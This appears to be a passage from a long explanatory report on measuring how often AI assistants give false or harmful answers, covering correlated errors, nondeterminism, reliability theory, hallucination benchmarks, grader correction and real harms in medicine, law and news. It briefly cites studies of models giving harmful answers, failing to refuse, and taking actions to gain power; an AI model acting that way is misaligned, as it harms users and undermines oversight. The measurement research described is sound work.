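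In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeated prompts that mostly tested whether models would refuse harmful requests. Models that looked similar when he asked a few times sometimes had quite different failure rates when he asked many times, so at least some failures occur on some attempts and not others. He treats every answer as an independent trial, but calls this an abstraction and warns that it may make the estimates look more certain than they are. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) simply assumes independence, on the grounds that each call uses a different random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much the answers vary. Changing the seed and temperature does not remove a model's bias toward a wrong answer.

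Liu's experiments suggest that the mix of random and systematic errors depends partly on settings the operator controls. At a temperature of 0.2, one small model's paired answers to a set of yes-or-no questions differed in correctness only about 0.6% of the time, and a vote among three answers could have improved its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Another model gained nothing from a vote among five answers at that temperature, but gained 2.57 points at a temperature of 2. However, the higher temperature also made its single answers less accurate, so part of the gain only made up for that loss.

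### Errors that different models share

Asking different companies' models may not give an operator independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

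In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement among 15 models that answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was often still wrong.

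The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is a little too strong. On average, the models were wrong about 25% of the time. If they had failed independently, a majority of them would have been wrong on about 2% of questions, but the vote was wrong on nearly 16%. Flawed questions explain some of this gap. A few referred to documents that the researchers had not given to the models, and one contained a mistake.

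Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is inevitable, because an event that surprises one forecaster will surprise most others, but the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently. Llama is also the larger model, and Tan and colleagues' questions did not offer a short list of tempting wrong options. A second model can therefore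 be a useful check, even if its errors are not independent of the first model's.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Assistants usually aren't perfectly repeatable even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different responses when asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City".

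The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

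Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant software so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new software, up from 26, though the company had not put much effort into making it fast.

Answers can vary without being wrong. Queens is part of New York City, so the two answers about Feynman's birthplace do not contradict each other. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero, and every version worked correctly.

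Always taking the likeliest token works roughly like a vote among an unlimited number of sampled answers. It removes occasional errors and leaves only the falsehoods that the model rates most likely. These remaining errors are systematic, so engineers can at least reproduce them and check whether a correction has worked. But people rarely ask a question in exactly the same words, and Broadwater cites earlier research in which small changes in wording substantially changed models' answers, so even a perfectly repeatable assistant may seem erratic to its users.

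### How fixed faults can still have a failure rate

Specialists in software reliability had this argument long before language models existed. Bev Littlewood, whose first paper on the subject appeared in 1973, accepts that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, he argues that the uncertainty comes from the outside world, because nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. When an opponent objected that the environment was random rather than the software, Littlewood replied "Exactly". Failures therefore arrive at random, and it makes sense to speak of their rate.

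The argument extends easily to assistants. Let s(q) be the share of users' questions that are question q, and e(q) the probability that the assistant answers q wrongly. Then

error rate = Σ s(q) × e(q)

with the sum taken over all questions. The shares s(q) make up the operational profile, the mix of questions that the assistant meets in real use. For the erratic assistant, e(q) is 0.01 everywhere. For the consistent one it is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. Both have a genuine error rate of 1%, and neither Littlewood's argument nor the formula requires anyone to decide whether the errors are random.

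The two assistants' error rates differ, however, when the profile changes. Suppose that the consistent assistant's errors all concern one drug, which accounts for 1% of questions. If a newspaper reports a dangerous side effect and the drug's share of questions rises to 10%, the assistant's error rate also rises to about 10%, even though the software is unchanged. The erratic assistant would still be wrong 1% of the time. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where a system trained on a university hospital's patients makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

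*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists strict conditions for inferring a low failure rate from past operation. The software version must not change, the mix of inputs must match the intended future use, and the failure count must not miss any failures. A developer who updates an assistant every few weeks breaks the first condition, users break the second whenever their interests change, and a false answer that nobody recognises as false breaks the third.

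Littlewood's reasoning supports the practical part of Braband and Schäbe's proposal. An assistant can take a share of a risk budget even if its faults are systematic, as long as somebody has measured its error rate under a realistic usage profile and keeps watching for changes. Littlewood's reasoning does not justify treating repeated answers, or a second model's answers, as independent safeguards.

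### Leveson's objection: reliability is not safety

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to using failure rates, however accurate, as a measure of safety. Reliability means that a component does what its specification requires, and safety means that the system does not cause unacceptable harm. A system can have one without the other. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors probably gave a brief false signal of ground contact. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The designers had overlooked how the parts would interact, so the mission failed even though nothing had worn out and the software had followed its specification.

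An assistant can cause harm without saying anything false. If a parent asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller without mentioning that it is for a toddler, the assistant may correctly state the adult dose. Its error rate is unchanged, but the child may get far too much. Conversely, an assistant that gets half of all film release dates wrong is very unreliable but hurts nobody.

Reliability researchers have partly accepted this view. Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists among the field's research priorities a shift from software reliability to measures of how far users can depend on a complete system. Despite Leveson's objection, an error rate is still useful where the hazard is itself a false statement, such as a wrong dose. Fewer false statements should then mean less harm, unless people check less as a result. But the objection does mean that staying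 within a tolerable failure rate cannot show that an assistant is safe.

### Where the standards for AI stand

The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), which engineers usually call TR 5469. It describes three applications: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Guarding AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions is essentially Braband and Schäbe's second way out.

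TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. He mainly criticises the report for describing an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it. This description does not fit aircraft controls in which a neural network itself adjusts the commands. Ladkin excludes language models from his analysis, but the description fits them better, since conventional software draws tokens from probabilities that the model supplies. Existing methods could cover that software, but the model is more difficult. A 2022 draft of the report, which Ladkin reprints, acknowledges that some models are too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify.

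Ladkin suggests that for a system of this type, engineers need to know which queries the algorithm will put to the model and whether the model is accurate on them. This is reasonable for a machine with a fixed task, but nobody can list every query a general-purpose assistant will receive, because people may ask it about anything.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says the scope will not change and the series will include specific material on machine learning. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, a collection of examples, had reached committee draft by 2026, and the comment period closed on 11 April.

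## Measuring how often an assistant confabulates

Testers have to decide what an assistant's error rate should count before anyone can assign the assistant a share of a risk budget. Their choices can change the measured rate more than tenfold for the same model.

### Claims, answers and conversations

In December 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access looked for errors. The news site Aigazine reported these results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

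| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate per answer is higher because one false claim is enough to spoil an answer. If an answer makes k claims and each is false with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is false is

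1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being false, an answer with seven claims has a 5.5% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance. OpenAI's figure of 5.8% would correspond to about seven claims per answer. Many ChatGPT answers make far more claims than that, so either the false claims tend to cluster in the same answers or many of them are too minor to count as major errors.

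The chance of an error grows over a conversation. If 5.8% of answers contain a major error and errors are independent, a user who gets ten answers has a 45% chance of getting at least one that does.

Developers can lower the confabulation rate per claim or per answer without making anyone safer. If an answer makes ten claims and one is a wrong dose, 10% of its claims are false. Adding 90 obvious truths lowers that to 1%, but the patient gets the same wrong dose. Shorter answers lower the rate per answer, even if users then have to ask more questions to learn the same things. The best unit is the one used in the harm calculation. For the assistant that answers dose questions, that unit is the answer, because each wrong dose is one opportunity for harm.

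### Three error rates from one test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, asks them factual questions about six fields, including health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. By the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra later that month.

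This doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. Assume that it answers 60% of the questions correctly. It then fails on the other 40% and gives a wrong answer to 59% of those:

0.59 × 0.40 = 0.236

At the assumed accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra answers about 24% of all questions wrongly and, leaving partial answers aside, abstains on 16%. When it does answer, there is a 28% chance that the answer is wrong. The assumed accuracy may be a little low, since Artificial Analysis ranked the model's accuracy second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. If its accuracy were 68%, the best score on the test at the start of November, it would answer 19% of all questions wrongly.

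Two of the other models need no assumption, because the company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If h is the hallucination rate and everything is written as a fraction,

accuracy = (net score + h) ÷ (1 + h)

Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 54, which gives the accuracies in this table.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
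|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 60% (assumed) | 24% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

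A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves, if the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still gets the same 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

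The hallucination rate is useful for comparing how readily models guess, as Artificial Analysis intended, but it would be a poor basis for a safety limit. The number of people harmed depends on how many wrong answers users receive, so the limit should apply to wrong answers as a share of all questions.

### Hard tests and everyday questions

A test that every model passes can't show which model is better, so testers keep their tests hard. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. The company also compares scores on its published questions with scores on questions it keeps secret, to check whether the published ones have become unreliable, as they could if developers trained models on them. Across 86 models, the two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2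 points on average, so there is little sign that the published questions have become unreliable. But a hard test, even one that developers haven't trained their models on, can't show how often an assistant is wrong about the things people normally ask.

The two kinds of measurement can give very different results. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for the old one on an internal benchmark. Both tests show a large improvement, but the new model's rate is about twelve times as high on the first test as on the second. The 51% comes from the older version of Artificial Analysis's test, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor.

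OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* that the company had published "barely any details" about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies gave a rate of 4.2%, one from later that afternoon gave 2%, and by the next day the figure was 4.2% again. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

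OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Noise of that size hardly matters for a score of 70%, but it could double a rate of 4.2% or reduce it to almost nothing. Outsiders could better judge how much of the change was chance if they knew the number of test items. With 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for 5,000 items.

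OpenAI also notes in the announcement that the scores are the highest reached at any level of effort (how long the model reasons before it answers), and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from that of the tested models. Anyone who enforces a limit should measure the assistant at the settings its users get.

In another test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model answer instead. The company then counted how often the new model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. An October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on flagged cases.

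OpenAI warns against reading these results as error rates in production, because it chose conversations that are especially likely to bring out false answers. The test may also leave out some of the assistant's most dangerous errors, since users can flag only the errors they notice. A patient wrongly told that ainovirine is fine with food would have no reason to object, so that conversation would never enter the test.

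To find the rate that a limit should apply to, an operator would have to check every answer in a random sample from everyday use, including those that nobody complained about.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

People can't check millions of answers, so developers usually use a language model to grade them, but these graders make mistakes too. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, human reviewers agreed with the company's automatic grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did, so human judgement is not a perfect standard either.

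An imperfect grader does most damage when errors are rare. Suppose that an assistant gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of its answers. The grader flags 90% of the wrong answers, but also flags 1% of the correct ones by mistake. In 100,000 answers, there are

- 100 wrong answers, of which the grader flags 90
- 99,900 correct answers, of which it flags 999

The grader flags 1,089 answers, or 1.09%, which is about eleven times the true error rate. Only one flagged answer in twelve is wrong.

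Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. They correct for it with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001

The correction gives the right result here only because the example supplies the exact false-alarm rate. If the operator believed that rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give an error rate of 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the operator believed it was 1.1%, the formula would give a negative error rate. People would have to check about 38,000 correct answers by hand to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and even that precision is too low for measuring an error rate of 0.1%.

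When errors are common, the same uncertainty hardly matters. If 20% of the answers were wrong, using a false-alarm rate of 1.1% in the formula would still give an estimate of 19.9%. Automatic graders therefore suit hard tests, where models make many errors, but are much less reliable for confirming that an assistant in everyday use stays below a strict limit.

When errors are rare, it is better to have people check every answer the grader flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000 and find 90 real errors. Dividing 90 by the detection rate of 0.9 gives 100, the true number of errors. False alarms take up reviewers' time but no longer distort the estimate. A mistaken detection rate also has little effect. If the operator believed that the grader caught only 80% of errors, the estimate would be about 113 errors instead of 100.

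To measure the detection rate, the operator still needs wrong answers that somebody found without using the grader. Reading unflagged answers is a slow way to find them, since only about one in 9,900 is wrong. Patient complaints and pharmacists' corrections are quicker to collect, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

### How many correct answers are enough

A test without errors can't prove an error rate of zero, but it can rule out high ones. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator can rule out a rate of p at 95% confidence if a run that good would happen less than 5% of the time:

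(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The table applies it to the dose assistant, which gets a million questions a year, assuming a pharmacist needs five minutes to check an answer.

| Limit to support | Error-free answers needed | Time to collect them | Time to check them |
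|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 hours | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 26 hours | 250 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 years | 250,000 hours |

A small team of pharmacists could check enough answers in a couple of weeks to test whether an assistant meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 from the dose calculation. Testing a limit of 1 in a million would take a single pharmacist more than a century. If a grader selects the answers to check and catches only 90% of the errors, each sample has to be about a ninth larger.

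The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the assistant meets the limit. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would still have a 5% chance of answering all 3,000 questions correctly and passing. An operator who tests twenty such assistants, or twenty versions of one, can expect one to pass by luck.

Good assistants often fail the same test. An assistant with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Operators can make the test fairer by asking more questions and permitting a few errors. One error in about 4,700 answers provides the same confidence as none in 3,000, and so do two in 6,300. The assistant at half the limit would pass this last version 39% of the time. The operator has to choose the number of questions in advance, because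 continuing until the results look good will overstate how safe the assistant is.

### Clustered questions, changing use and model updates

The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent. Like any inference from past operation, it also assumes that the model and the mix of questions stay the same.

Suppose that an operator gets 3,000 correct answers by asking ten questions about each of 300 drugs. If the assistant either knows a drug or doesn't, the other nine questions about it add nothing. The operator really has 300 independent results, which support a limit of 1% and not 0.1%. In less extreme cases, statisticians calculate an effective number of answers:

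effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5 for the drug questions, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 independent ones and support a limit of 0.55%. Random samples from real use also have clusters, because one patient may ask about the same drug twenty times, so it is better to sample one question from each of many users than many questions from a few.

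Suppose that the 3,000 answers were independent, but that a new drug comes out after the test and soon accounts for 2% of questions. The test contains no evidence about that drug. In the worst case, the assistant gets every question about it wrong, so the highest error rate consistent with the evidence rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. If the operator then checks 300 answers about the drug and finds no errors, the limit for those questions falls from 100% to 1%. They now add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall limit, which falls to about 0.12%. Operators who watch for new topics can test those separately instead of repeating the whole test.

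Model updates are harder to deal with, because an update can affect any answer. In OpenAI's tests, the share of false claims rose from 1.1% to 1.5% between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking before it fell to 0.8%, so a newer model is not necessarily more accurate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks later. The dose assistant would have received about 200,000 questions in that time, far fewer than the three million needed to support a limit of one in a million.

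An operator can keep using the old version, if the developer still offers it, or treat the old version's record as partial evidence about the new one, though how much that record should count is a matter of judgement. The operator also needs new questions for each test. If a developer corrects the errors a test revealed and then repeats the same questions, the second result shows that the corrections worked but provides little evidence about the errors the first test missed.

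### The limits of testing

Two articles from 1993 examined the limits of testing in general. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software. By the rule of three, testing for a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers 34 years, running continuously.

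Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers correct its faults, but reaching such low rates this way would also take an impractical amount of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and multiply the versions' failure rates, but showing that the versions fail independently would again take far too much testing.

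Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record says about the future. If someone knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about half. For an assistant with n correct answers behind it, the chance that the next m answers are also correct is roughly

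n ÷ (n + m)

After an assistant gives 3,000 correct answers in a row, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will be correct too. If it gives a million answers a year, the chance that it will then go a whole year without an error is 0.3%. To be 90% confident of an error-free year, the operator would need to have seen nine million answers without an error.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered what else might justify more confidence, such as good development methods and models of how a system's parts fail. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to confirm the very low failure rates that some critical systems need. An operator who has evidence beyond the test results can start from a more favourable assumption than complete ignorance, but has to defend that choice.

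These arguments are less discouraging for language assistants than for aircraft software. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires thousands of tests rather than billions, and a popular assistant answers more questions in a day than most test programmes could include. But Butler and Finelli's problem still applies to much stricter limits. Supporting the strictest limit in the dose example, 1 in 10 million, would take 30 million correct answers, or 30 years of questions. An assistant's failures are also usually harder to notice, because the crew usually finds out when a flight computer crashes, but a wrong dose looks just like a right one until somebody checks it.

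### Estimating rare errors without waiting for them

Researchers have tried to get more information from each question by estimating the probability that a model fails on it, rather than asking it once and recording whether the answer was right. Broadwater did this by repeatedly putting about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk to four models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. When he asked each prompt three times at temperature zero, as ordinary benchmarks might, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. He then asked each prompt 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers per model, and had a language model classify them. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower than in the first test.

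He multiplied the failure rates by a request count to estimate how many incidents a service could expect. The results depended heavily on what he counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 requests | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma looks about 4, 11 or 2.5 times as bad as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. None of these definitions covers false statements, but operators who measure confabulation also have to define an error, including whether an outdated dose or a missing warning counts as one.

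Broadwater also repeated the test at higher temperatures. Three models changed little, but GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, so testing at temperature zero does not always give a model's lowest failure rate.

Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 repetitions per prompt, after which an operator would learn more by adding prompts. The 9,000 answers are extremely clustered because they all respond to the same 90 prompts. If a model always passed or always failed on a given prompt, even a perfect result would support an upper limit of only about 3% on the failure rate. When he compared temperatures, Broadwater allowed for this clustering by calculating the margins of error from the variation between prompts.

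In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues predicted failures among far more questions than they tested. They first estimated the probability that each test question would produce a particular bad output, either by sampling many answers or, if the output was a specific piece of text, by calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities. They then looked only at the questions with the highest probabilities. The larger the set of questions, the riskier its riskiest question usually is. They found that this increase follows a regular pattern, which they extended to the number of questions expected in real use.

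In a simplified example with invented numbers, the riskiest of 100 dose questions has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a tenfold overdose. The riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million questions will have a 1 in 100 chance. An operator who asked each of the 10,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no overdose, and so would have no warning of that higher risk.

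Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviour such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. They did not forecast false statements, but the method could in principle work for any error an operator can define precisely enough to calculate its probability, such as recommending a tenfold overdose of a named drug. Forecasting false statements in general would be much harder, because there are countless ways to be wrong.

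The forecast also assumes that future questions will come from the same mix as the test questions. Extrapolating from 10,000 questions to 10 million can't reveal errors about a drug released after the test, even if the assistant answers every question about that drug incorrectly.

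## Which harms grow with the error rate

The calculation for the dose assistant assumed that harm is proportional to the error rate, so that half as many errors would mean half as many injuries. The general formula is

expected harm = volume × error rate × reliance × severity

Volume is the number of answers, reliance is the share of wrong answers that somebody acts on without noticing the mistake, and severity is the average harm when that happens. Harm is proportional to the error rate only if these three factors stay the same when the rate changes, and often they don't. People may ask a more accurate assistant more questions and check its answers less, and the remaining errors may be milder or worse than the ones the developer removed.

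### Wrong facts in clinical notes

Some doctors use software that turns the transcript of a consultation into a note for the patient's file. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined 450 such notes in 18 experiments, most of which used mock consultations and different instructions to GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. The doctors rated 84 of these errors, about one for every five notes, as major because they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

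As a first guess, it seems fair to assume that major errors grow in proportion to all errors. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, unsupported statements rose from 9 to 54 compared with an earlier version, and major ones rose from 4 to 25, so the share of major errors hardly changed (44% and 46%). Another change to the instructions added a few errors that were mostly minor, so the share isn't always constant. Each experiment had only 25 notes, too few to settle the matter.

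The model made 370 major errors in these notes, meaning errors the doctors considered important enough to affect care. Of these, 286 were omissions and 84 were false statements. Halving the number of false statements would eliminate only 42 major errors, or 11% of the total.

Asgari and colleagues then combined likelihood and severity in a grid, as makers of medical devices do. The grid is too coarse to show proportional changes, because an error that occurs in 12% of notes gets the same likelihood grade, "medium", as one that occurs in 50%. The lowest grade is for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, but 25 notes are too few to establish a rate that low. An error that appears in none of the 25 could still occur in 11% of all notes, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

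All of these researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product wrote the notes. The study involved no real patients, so it can't show how many errors a busy doctor would catch before signing a note, or how many patients the missed errors would harm. Few other studies have looked at the risk to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed it.

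### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of nonexistent cases. The list had 2,334 entries when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him on 23 November.

The number of cases rose for years while models improved. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 14 entries involving American lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. One reason is probably that lawyers use AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which raises the count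 without any increase in harm.

The count has recently started to fall, though the latest quarters are incomplete. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models for the fall, which would fit a proportional relationship. But the list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions date from before the fourth quarter, and more cases from the third quarter will probably turn up.

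Nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-generated text, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has the same weakness because it combines suspected and confirmed cases. The list also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. A judge can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but Hicks warns that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. If better models invent fewer cases but still produce bad arguments, the number of new entries will fall faster than the harm.

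In legal work, reliance probably matters more than the error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, even though they searched legal documents before answering. At rates like these, lawyers who use the tools must often see false output. Vaquill has only 587 entries involving American lawyers since 2023, so either lawyers catch most of the errors or courts miss them.

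Penalties also vary in severity. Among the American lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median penalty was $3,000 and the largest was over $110,000. Severity depends partly on what the lawyer does afterward. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

### Errors in answers about the news

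The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They reviewed 3,000 answers to questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025). AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

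Of these figures, the 20% is the closest to an error rate for confabulation. A missing source is a fault, but it doesn't make a statement false.

An earlier BBC study found significant problems in more than half of the answers it checked. The EBU and BBC report improvements since then, but caution that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with that study. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

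Meanwhile, the share of people who get news from assistants rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey. If each user asks as many questions as before, the share of answers with major inaccuracies would have to fall from 20% to 14% to keep the number of such answers constant.

Chatbots did better in a newer test of a narrower problem. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked them about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is probably easier for a chatbot than an ordinary news question, because fact-checkers have often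 already written about it.

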